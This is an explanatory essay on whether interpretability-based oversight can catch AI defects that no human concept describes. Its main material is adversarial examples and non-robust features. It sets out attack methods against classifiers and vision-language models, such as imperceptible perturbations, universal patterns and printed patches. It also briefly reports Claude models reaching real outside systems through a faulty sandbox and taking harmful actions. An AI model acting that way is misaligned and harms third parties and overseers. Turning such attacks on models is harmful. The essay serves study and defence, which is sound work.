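# Failures that no human-legible concept describes and what oversight can do about them

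## What does it mean to say that no human concept describes a defect?

Some mistakes by neural networks depend on properties of the input that people have no word for or cannot perceive. The standard example comes from image classifiers, which are programs that label what a photograph shows. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern to it. The pattern changed each colour value by at most about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but GoogLeNet gave it a different label. An input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

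This weakness also appears in models newer than GoogLeNet. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack in which imperceptible changes to a picture of a military tank cause a model that answers in sentences to describe an ambulance.

A defect is a property of a model that makes it behave wrongly on some inputs, whether or not anyone can describe those inputs. To find a defect before it does damage, people would normally ask what the model is responding to. For the altered photograph, the full answer is a list of tiny numbers, one for each colour value in the image.

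### How a network gets from an input to an answer

A neural network receives a photograph as the brightness values of its pixels, and a text as a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of one). The network's basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the previous one. These intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer's output determines the label or the next word. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what the activations will represent.

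This arithmetic explains much of what happens with the photograph. If a neuron has weights *w* and input *x*, its total is *w·x*. An attacker who changes every entry of *x* by a small amount *ε*, in the direction of the matching weight's sign, raises the total by *εmn*, where *n* is the number of entries and *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. If *m* is, say, 0.01, changing each entry by only 0.007 raises the total by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like this sum for the same attack to work on them.

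A feature is any quantity that can be computed from an input and that a model can use. Examples are how furry an animal looks and the degree to which a photograph contains the attacker's pattern. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits among the things called features.

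The activations of a layer with *d* neurons define a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the activations, and the size of the sum shows how strongly the corresponding feature is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this picture as a useful approximation, since some features are curved or spread over several subspaces.

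A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate these features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a dictionary entry most strongly and give the entry a label, such as "Hebrew text".

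### Checking a model by explaining it

Explanation-based oversight means checking a model by describing what it computes and having someone judge that description. According to Anthropic (2025), mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, aims to describe their transformations "in human-understandable language", first by finding features and then by working out how they interact.

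The procedure has three steps. First, someone describes which text a neuron fires on and which words it pushes the output towards. Second, someone checks the description against the model, by predicting the neuron's activity on new inputs or by switching the neuron off to see whether the output changes as the description implies. Third, a person decides whether the model should behave that way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons and their descriptions help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in language models that have had extra training.

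The middle step is easy to get wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John, so an overseer who relied on it would miss what the neuron does.

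The last step depends on the judge having the right concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. The ability matters most for oversight because an examiner can test it, so a concept here is a category that a person can learn, apply to new cases and teach to others. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, so that a network can have concepts no human shares. A feature is legible if people can use concepts they have to describe it accurately enough to predict when it will be present.

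There is a tradeoff between how faithful an account of a network is and how legible it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have an exact account of any network they can run, namely the computation itself, and nobody thinks that this amounts to understanding it. An account has to be short enough for a person to judge, and shortening it leaves something out.

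### Four cases

The phrase "no human concept describes it" covers four situations, which call for different responses from an overseer.

The mildest case is a feature that people have no word for yet but can learn to recognise once someone shows it to them. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn to make the same distinction. Hewitt and colleagues cite a much harder example from chess, in which researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players did not know, then taught them to four leading grandmasters. Teaching solves this problem if someone first notices the feature.

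An imperceptible feature is one that an instrument or a model can measure but human senses do not register, so teaching people about it does not help them perceive it. The pattern in the altered photograph is an example. A computer can find it immediately by subtracting the original from the copy. An overseer who has only the copy has a harder task, because they need to know which pattern the instrument should measure.

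An unsummarisable feature is one whose only accurate description is too long for a person to use. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use a counting argument to approach the idea. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be more ways of dividing those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, so a list can always describe a division, but the list can be too long to use. Twenty units that are either on or off have 1,048,576 joint states, and writing down an arbitrary division of them takes about a million yes-or-no entries. Most such divisions are noise that no model uses, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, so the count shows only that unsummarisable features are possible. An overseer who meets a real one has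 to settle for a short rule that is right most of the time, and the defect may well be among the cases the rule gets wrong.

A description's length can also be a problem, even when every part is legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. It may well be possible to summarize some of those neurons together, so the count does not measure the length of the shortest description. But it does suggest that a neuron-by-neuron description gets longer as models grow.

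The fourth case is interference, an error produced by several features that share internal directions, so that no single feature is at fault. For example, suppose a model refuses any request for which its "weapon" reading exceeds 0.5, and the directions for opera, tax law and beekeeping each overlap with the weapon direction by 0.2. A beekeeper asks whether opera tickets are tax-deductible. All three features are present at full strength, so the weapon reading comes to 0.6 and the model refuses. Every feature involved is legible, and the network has correctly detected opera, tax law and beekeeping. One can compute the spillover and name it, but it corresponds to nothing in the question. An overseer can measure the overlaps or try to reduce them, but won't find the error by looking for one faulty feature.

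How often this happens depends on how much superposition real networks contain, and researchers disagree about that. The classic evidence for superposition was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this and similar cases, and that networks do not combine unrelated things arbitrarily. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and expects it mainly in the residual stream, the running total that the layers of a language model read from and add to. If Linsefors is right, evidence about single neurons does not rule out interference,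 because the overlaps would be elsewhere.

### Inputs, features and behaviour

Any of three things can be illegible: the input, the internal feature, or the resulting behaviour. In the altered photograph, the relevant part of the input is invisible, but the behaviour, a wrong label, is obvious. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts. Everybody could see the board and the move, but according to Hewitt and colleagues, the general concept behind the move is still not understood.

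Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal change that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. One sentence describes the effect completely, but someone reading the answers one at a time would almost certainly miss it.

Harmful behaviour is usually easier to describe, since harm is damage to something people already care about and can name. Pierucci and colleagues recount a case from 2026 in which Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were working in simulated cybersecurity exercises without internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach other organisations' real systems, where they took harmful actions. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not, and making it clearer that the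 situation was real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. The harm is therefore easy to describe, but its cause remains unsettled. The cause may be quite ordinary, and Pierucci and colleagues do not present the case as an example of an alien concept.

The exceptions are harms that appear only in aggregate. A slight bias across a million loan decisions can leave each one looking reasonable, and nobody can see the harm until someone chooses the right statistic.

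### What would count as evidence

Before claiming that a feature lies beyond human concepts, researchers have to show that the feature exists. Pierucci and colleagues ask them to find the same internal structure in different contexts, and to show that changing it affects the output in a way that changing random directions by the same amount does not. They also ask researchers to test the effect on different data from those in which they found it. A failed description means little until the structure passes these tests. After that, labels that keep changing while the structure stays the same would be evidence that the feature lies beyond human concepts. They would not be proof, because researchers may later find an ordinary label for a feature that has a clear causal role but no label yet.

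That has arguably happened on a large scale. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools, and says that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used prediction tests to evaluate descriptions of language-model neurons and also conclude that the neurons can be described concisely. Anyone who had earlier declared the last layer of InceptionV1 beyond human concepts would have mistaken problems with the architecture and tools for a limit of human thought.

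It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a human concept does describe a defect. Many interpretability methods start from a category the researcher chose in advance, so they find familiar concepts whatever else the model contains. Attaching a label therefore proves little by itself. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that a feature can have a sensible label even if it doesn't match the concept people use, or if the label doesn't capture what the feature does in the computation.

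There are also general arguments on both sides, though they don't settle whether a human concept describes any particular feature. Language models learn mostly from human writing, which pushes them towards human categories, and some people expect the remaining gap to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once systems surpass people, because people cannot yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack. The student essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* takes a sensible middle position, arguing that there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than the features people use, but that physics and mathematics have replaced their basic concepts before and could do so again.

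No experiment can establish that no concept could ever describe a feature, since someone might later coin a word for it. Researchers can test the narrower claim that a particular group of people, given a set amount of teaching and a description of limited length, cannot predict when the feature will be present in new cases. That is nearly all an overseer with a deadline needs to know.

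## Do image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

The altered photograph shows that a pattern too faint for people to notice can change a classifier's answer. Most early explanations treated this as a kind of malfunction, unrelated to how the classifier tells cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence against this. Networks trained on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people could recognise ordinary photographs.

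### From faint noise to printed stickers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich" by changing the colour values by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

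The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. One classifier was still right about half the time on handwritten digits that random noise had made barely readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that images altered to fool one network often caused errors in others, including networks trained on separate images. Among their digit classifiers, these images caused errors 2 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. The carryover suggests that the faults are not peculiar to one network, since such faults should not carry over at all.

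Three years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed single patterns that each change a network's label for most images they are added to. Their procedure goes through 10,000 photographs. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the procedure makes the smallest addition to the pattern that does change it, then trims the pattern back to the permitted size. The limit was 10 on a scale where the brightest value in a typical image is about 250. The patterns changed between 78 and 94 percent of the labels, depending on the network, on 50,000 photographs not used in the search. A pattern computed for the network VGG-19 also changed more than half the labels given by each of five other networks.

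Such patterns can be made to survive camera noise and changes of angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised an object's colouring over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors at once. They 3D-printed a turtle with this kind of colouring and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs out of 100.

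*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When a printed sticker was placed next to the banana, the same network answered "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. Anyone can see the sticker, though Brown and colleagues point out that people might take it for art. The puzzle is why their patches were more effective at producing the label "toaster" than a picture of a real toaster.

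### Texture and shape

Classifiers also respond to features that people can see but had not expected to matter. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual design for image classifiers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people named the shape in 95.9 percent, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave the texture in 77.9 percent.

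Classifiers may rely on texture partly because it is usually enough to label ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to hold an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of randomly chosen paintings replaced the original textures. The share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture rose from 22 to 81 percent.

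Later work has considerably weakened the texture claim. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the bias mainly to training methods, not network design. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test itself. In the hybrid pictures, the texture fills the background as well as the object, and it includes colour and pieces of outline. Human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

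Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. When they smoothed away fine texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent of theirs. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 percent. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the network does without texture.

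Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a hybrid picture contained. They built a cleaner test that presents shape and texture separately. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Burgert and colleagues found, however, that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depend heavily on texture.

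Who is right matters little to an overseer, though, because people have words for both elephant skin and local outlines. Someone who expected a classifier to use shape and found that it used texture would have guessed wrong, but could correct the guess in one sentence.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues looked for features that people do not see. They first distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how well it still does so after someone alters the image. To keep the formulas short, they considered a task with two classes and wrote the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data.

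A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

where E stands for the average over the data. The product is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label, so a useful feature points to the right class on balance.

A feature is *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if it remains useful after an attacker has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed:

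E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*

Here *δ* stands for a permitted change to the image, and "inf" picks out the lowest value that any permitted change can produce.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some *ρ* clearly above zero but fails the second for every *γ* of zero or more. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

These definitions involve human perception only through the list of permitted changes, which researchers choose so that people will barely notice them. Ordinary training does not use that list. It adjusts the weights to use any feature that improves accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones that predict equally well.

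A classifier can be accurate by combining many features that are each only weakly predictive. Suppose it has 100 independent features, and each averages 0.3 in the direction of the true class with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone is right only about 62 percent of the time. Because the features are independent, averaging all 100 divides the standard deviation by ten, to 0.1, while the mean stays at 0.3. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

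Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 towards the wrong class. The mean becomes −0.3, and the average is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. But each feature has moved by less than its ordinary variation, so someone inspecting them one at a time would probably notice nothing odd.

A single strong feature that is right 95 percent of the time, also with a standard deviation of 1, must have a mean of about 1.64. The same shift lowers the mean to 1.04, and the feature is still right about 85 percent of the time. By the definitions above, the strong feature is robust to this attack and the weak ones are not. But the weak features together are right 99.9 percent of the time without the attack, so training for accuracy favours them. Even if the classifier also uses the strong feature and weights all 101 features in the statistically best way, the attack makes it wrong about 98 percent of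 the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained how the effects of many tiny shifts add up inside a network. Ilyas and colleagues add that a network can be sensitive to those shifts because the features involved help it classify ordinary images.

A feature can also be fragile because its signal is small but varies little within each class. Suppose some combination of pixel values averages 0.01 above zero for one class and 0.01 below zero for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.004. That combination identifies the class more than 99 percent of the time, but a change of 0.02 reverses the classification. A person would not notice that change, yet it is five standard deviations of the quantity the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues analyze this mismatch for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and prove that, for a given total amount of variation, the classifier is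 least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

### Training on labels that look wrong

None of this shows that real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which such features were the only ones that could teach a network the correct classes. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and with restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad kinds of animal. The procedure runs as follows:

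1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Take one training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "frog".
3. Alter the photograph in small steps to make the classifier answer "frog", while keeping the total change below a fixed limit.
4. Label the altered photograph "frog", although it still looks like a dog. Do the same with every other training photograph.
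5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on normal photographs with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the total change to an image was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, alters each by about 0.009, or a little over two levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

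Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In one version they picked a target at random for each photograph. In the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all the dogs became "frog" and all the cats became "deer". The new networks had these accuracies on normal test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
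| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so the networks learned a great deal from both altered sets. On restricted ImageNet, the networks could not have reached their scores just by learning which label is most frequent. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset, so a network that always answered "dog" might score nearly 60 percent, but neither altered set makes "dog" a common label. Random targets spread the labels evenly, and the fixed rule gives the dogs a different label.

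The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, even though its numbers are lower. With random targets, what a person sees in a photograph is almost unrelated to its label, so if the alterations added even a trace of something visibly frog-like, the network could learn a little about frogs from it. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the label perfectly, but a person who studied the set would conclude that things that look like dogs are called frogs, and would then get every normal test photograph wrong. Any network that relied on the same visible features would do just as badly. To label 43.7 percent of normal photographs correctly, the network had to learn from the alterations, despite an easy visible rule that would have led it to the wrong labels.

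The network did learn the visible rule to some extent. When Ilyas and colleagues tested it against the shifted labels, where "frog" was the right answer for a dog, its accuracy was 16.2 percent.

They also ran a control in which an adversarially trained classifier guided the alterations. Such a classifier has learned from attacked images, so small changes rarely alter its answers and the procedure adds little non-robust signal. With random targets, networks trained on the resulting photographs still scored 25.2 percent, which is well above chance and suggests that some robust signal leaks in. With fixed targets, they scored 5.8 percent on the correct labels and 65.5 percent on the shifted ones. With little non-robust signal to learn from, the networks mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for photographs of dogs.

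The result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test photographs, where the network trained with random targets scored 55 percent and the one trained with fixed targets scored 44 percent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and again found that the networks learned to classify normal photographs. However, these researchers argue that some adversarial examples do not use such features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images.

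### Filtering the training photographs

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, keeping the robust features and removing as much else as they could. They again used an adversarially trained classifier. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until its activations just before the classifier's output nearly matched those for the training photograph. They then gave the adjusted picture the training photograph's label. Since the unrelated photograph had nothing to do with that label, whatever remained of it could not help a network predict the class.

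Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way, without showing it any attacks. On CIFAR-10, it classified 85.4 percent of normal photographs correctly. Under attacks limited to a length of 0.25, it was right on 48.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for a network trained on the original photographs. At a length of 0.5, the figures were 21.9 percent and 0 percent. When they built the set with an ordinary classifier instead, the new network was right on 87.7 percent of normal photographs but only 0.8 percent under the weaker attack. All three networks were trained in the ordinary way, so much of the difference in fragility must come from the pictures.

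The filter was far from perfect. Under the stronger attack, the adversarially trained classifier that guided it was right on 70.9 percent of photographs, more than three times as often as the new network. Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap when they let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy was 61.6 percent with adversarial training and 2.0 percent with training on a robustified set. They conclude that the robustified sets still contain non-robust features.

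### Why attacks carry over between networks

If classes of photographs differ in useful but fragile ways, separately trained networks will tend to learn some of the same fragile features. An alteration that reverses those features for one network should then affect the others too. That would explain why networks trained on separate data also misclassified Szegedy and colleagues' altered images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five different architectures on the fixed-target set they had built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that classified normal photographs more accurately after this training were also misled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five is a small sample, and some architectures may be better learners in general. Still, one would expect this pattern if the alterations carry features that several networks use.

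People can sometimes see part of what the alterations contain if the alterations are averaged and shown separately from the photograph. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the alterations computed for several networks can bring out a recognisable shape, such as a frog. Someone looking at a single altered picture of a dog does not have this average to look at.

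The networks trained with fixed targets had no correctly labelled photographs to learn from. They learned to identify frogs from faint alterations to pictures of dogs, and this helped them recognise frogs in unaltered photographs. Unaltered photographs must therefore contain the same patterns, which predict what the photographs show but which people do not see.

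## Are these patterns real features of the data or accidents of the model?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and that standard attacks change those patterns. Their work leaves open how many adversarial examples work this way and whether the patterns belong to the things in the photographs or come from how people build and train networks.

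*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of comments on the experiments with replies in the online journal *Distill*, describes two possible worlds. In World 1, a network reacts strongly to a quantity unrelated to the right answer, perhaps because it has fitted accidents of its training set. In World 2, the quantity helps to classify new photographs, and the attacker reverses it. Better training could eventually remove World 1 errors, but World 2 errors would remain until networks learned different features.

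### Attacks that work on only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that World 1 errors also exist. A standard attack changes a picture in whatever direction makes the wrong label more likely, so it may pick up things that are typical of the wrong class. Turning a dog into a plane, for instance, may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack then reduced the sum

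L(*f*, *x*, target label) + average of L(*fᵢ*, *x*, true label)

where *f* is the attacked network, the *fᵢ* are the ten others, *x* is the picture, and L measures how far a network is from giving the stated label. The result is a picture that one network calls a plane and the other ten still call a dog.

Nakkiran tested the attack on new networks that had played no part in building it, then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which all the dogs become "frog". These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255:

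| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal photographs after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack works almost as well on its intended network but almost never works on others. A new network trained on the altered pictures learns the shifted labels and nothing useful about the true classes.

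Nakkiran also produced fragile networks from data with no faint pattern to exploit. The training set had 10,000 images, each all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can separate the classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. One network was trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and an attacker could then change its answer on almost every test image by shifting pixels by 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

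Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do, so fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate them. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why attacks carry over from one model to another, since models trained on the adversarial examples that did not carry over also did not learn to classify ordinary images.

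### How common are the bugs?

Crawford and colleagues call attacks like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and tried to count them. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs for the original photograph and for the altered one. They then divided the distance between the two averages by the usual distance for ordinary photographs from the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond to the alteration as they would to a real change of class, while a score near 0 means they barely respond, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network's weights.

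If attacks that score below 0.1 count as bugs, 64.3 percent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs when the attacker could change colours by one step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6 percent at three steps and 0.2 percent at eight. Bugs can be exploited with smaller changes, but a standard attack that is allowed larger changes mostly alters something that the copies also respond to.

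The bugs are also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to pictures made with Nakkiran's kind of attack, and the network returned to the right label for 85.7 percent of them. Pictures made with a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time after the same changes.

The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights shift slightly. It cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. But the average Euclidean length of the change needed to alter the features the copies share stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

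The measure counts anything the copies have in common as a feature of the data, so a flaw that every network of a given design develops will look like a feature. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect the measure to fail where training runs give very different results, and they think bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum.

### Did visible clues leak into the original experiment?

Ilyas and colleagues' control had already suggested that some robust signal leaks into the photographs with random targets. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage using ten features that provably survive small changes. Goh trained a linear model on those photographs using only these features, and it labelled 23.5 percent of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A more complex model might find more leakage. When trained on the photographs with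 fixed targets, however, Goh's model scored 6.81 percent, worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain that version of the experiment.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also points out a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature: a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can fit it. Suppose a number combines the amount of blue sky in a photograph with a meaningless quantity that tiny changes to the image can alter greatly. The number predicts "plane" because of the sky, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the meaningless part, but the photograph contains no hidden pattern. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures. They reply that the mixtures cannot explain the fixed-target result, because an attack would alter only the meaningless part and a new network would learn nothing from it about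 real frogs.

In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered photographs that were all mislabeled, and it still learned to classify normal ones. Wallace regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that errors can carry real information. A mediocre classifier might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which often holds. This answer seems correct, and it means Wallace's finding explains how the features pass from one network to another but doesn't show that they are unreal.

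### Features tied to one way of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. If someone adds a meaningless mark to every training picture of one class, a network will learn to use it. Li and colleagues assume that a truly useful feature, such as one people use, should help under many training methods.

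They compared four methods. Supervised learning uses labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's activations and measured its accuracy on normal photographs. For each method, a feature's relative usefulness is

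accuracy after training on images that contain only that feature ÷ accuracy after training on the original images

A feature's overall score is its lowest result across the four methods:

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The non-robust features are much more useful when training uses labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, their relative usefulness was 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.141 with diffusion. Attacks transfer well between different architectures if all the networks learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture is the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts. Here that means they fail under other training methods, whereas the term usually describes features that fail on other data.

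The results are valuable, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about what counts as useful. A network trained to fill in a missing patch of a photograph can do well from the large, visible contents without using a faint pattern. A low score may therefore mean only that the training method does little to make a network learn the pattern. Even so, if the original CIFAR-10 images gave an accuracy of 80 percent, a relative usefulness of 0.307 would mean an accuracy of about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent expected by chance. Unlike a planted mark, these patterns also occur in unaltered photographs.

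Li and colleagues also question the filtered training sets meant to contain only robust features. A network trained on such a set with ordinary supervised learning got only 3.52 percent of answers right under a stronger attack. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the weakness comes from the model itself. Crawford and colleagues instead blame the non-robust features that remain in such sets. On a network trained on their own filtered set, only 9.6 percent of successful attacks at eight steps scored as bugs.

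### How overlapping directions make a network vulnerable

Another explanation starts with interference inside the network, which superposition causes. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper, can illustrate this. The arrow for "wheel" points straight up, and the arrows for "fur" and "leaf" point 60 degrees to the left and right of it. The sheet has only two dimensions, so the three arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another. The network adds up the arrows for whatever it detects to get a point on the sheet, and it reads the amount of "wheel" from the point's height above the centre.

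A picture with no wheel might contain a faint 0.3 of fur and 0.3 of leaf. The sideways parts of their arrows cancel, and each arrow contributes 0.15 upwards, so the point ends up 0.3 above the centre, where 0.3 of a wheel would have put it. Later layers receive only the point, so they process it the same way in both cases.

In general, if feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, the network's reading of feature *j* is

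*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vⱼ · vᵢ*), summed over all *i* other than *j*

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so their overlaps add little to the reading of any one feature. An attacker can push many features slightly, each in proportion to its overlap with the target feature. If 99 other features each overlap with the target by 0.2, the best attack of a given total size moves the target's reading √(1 + 99 × 0.04), or about 2.2, times as far as it would without overlap.

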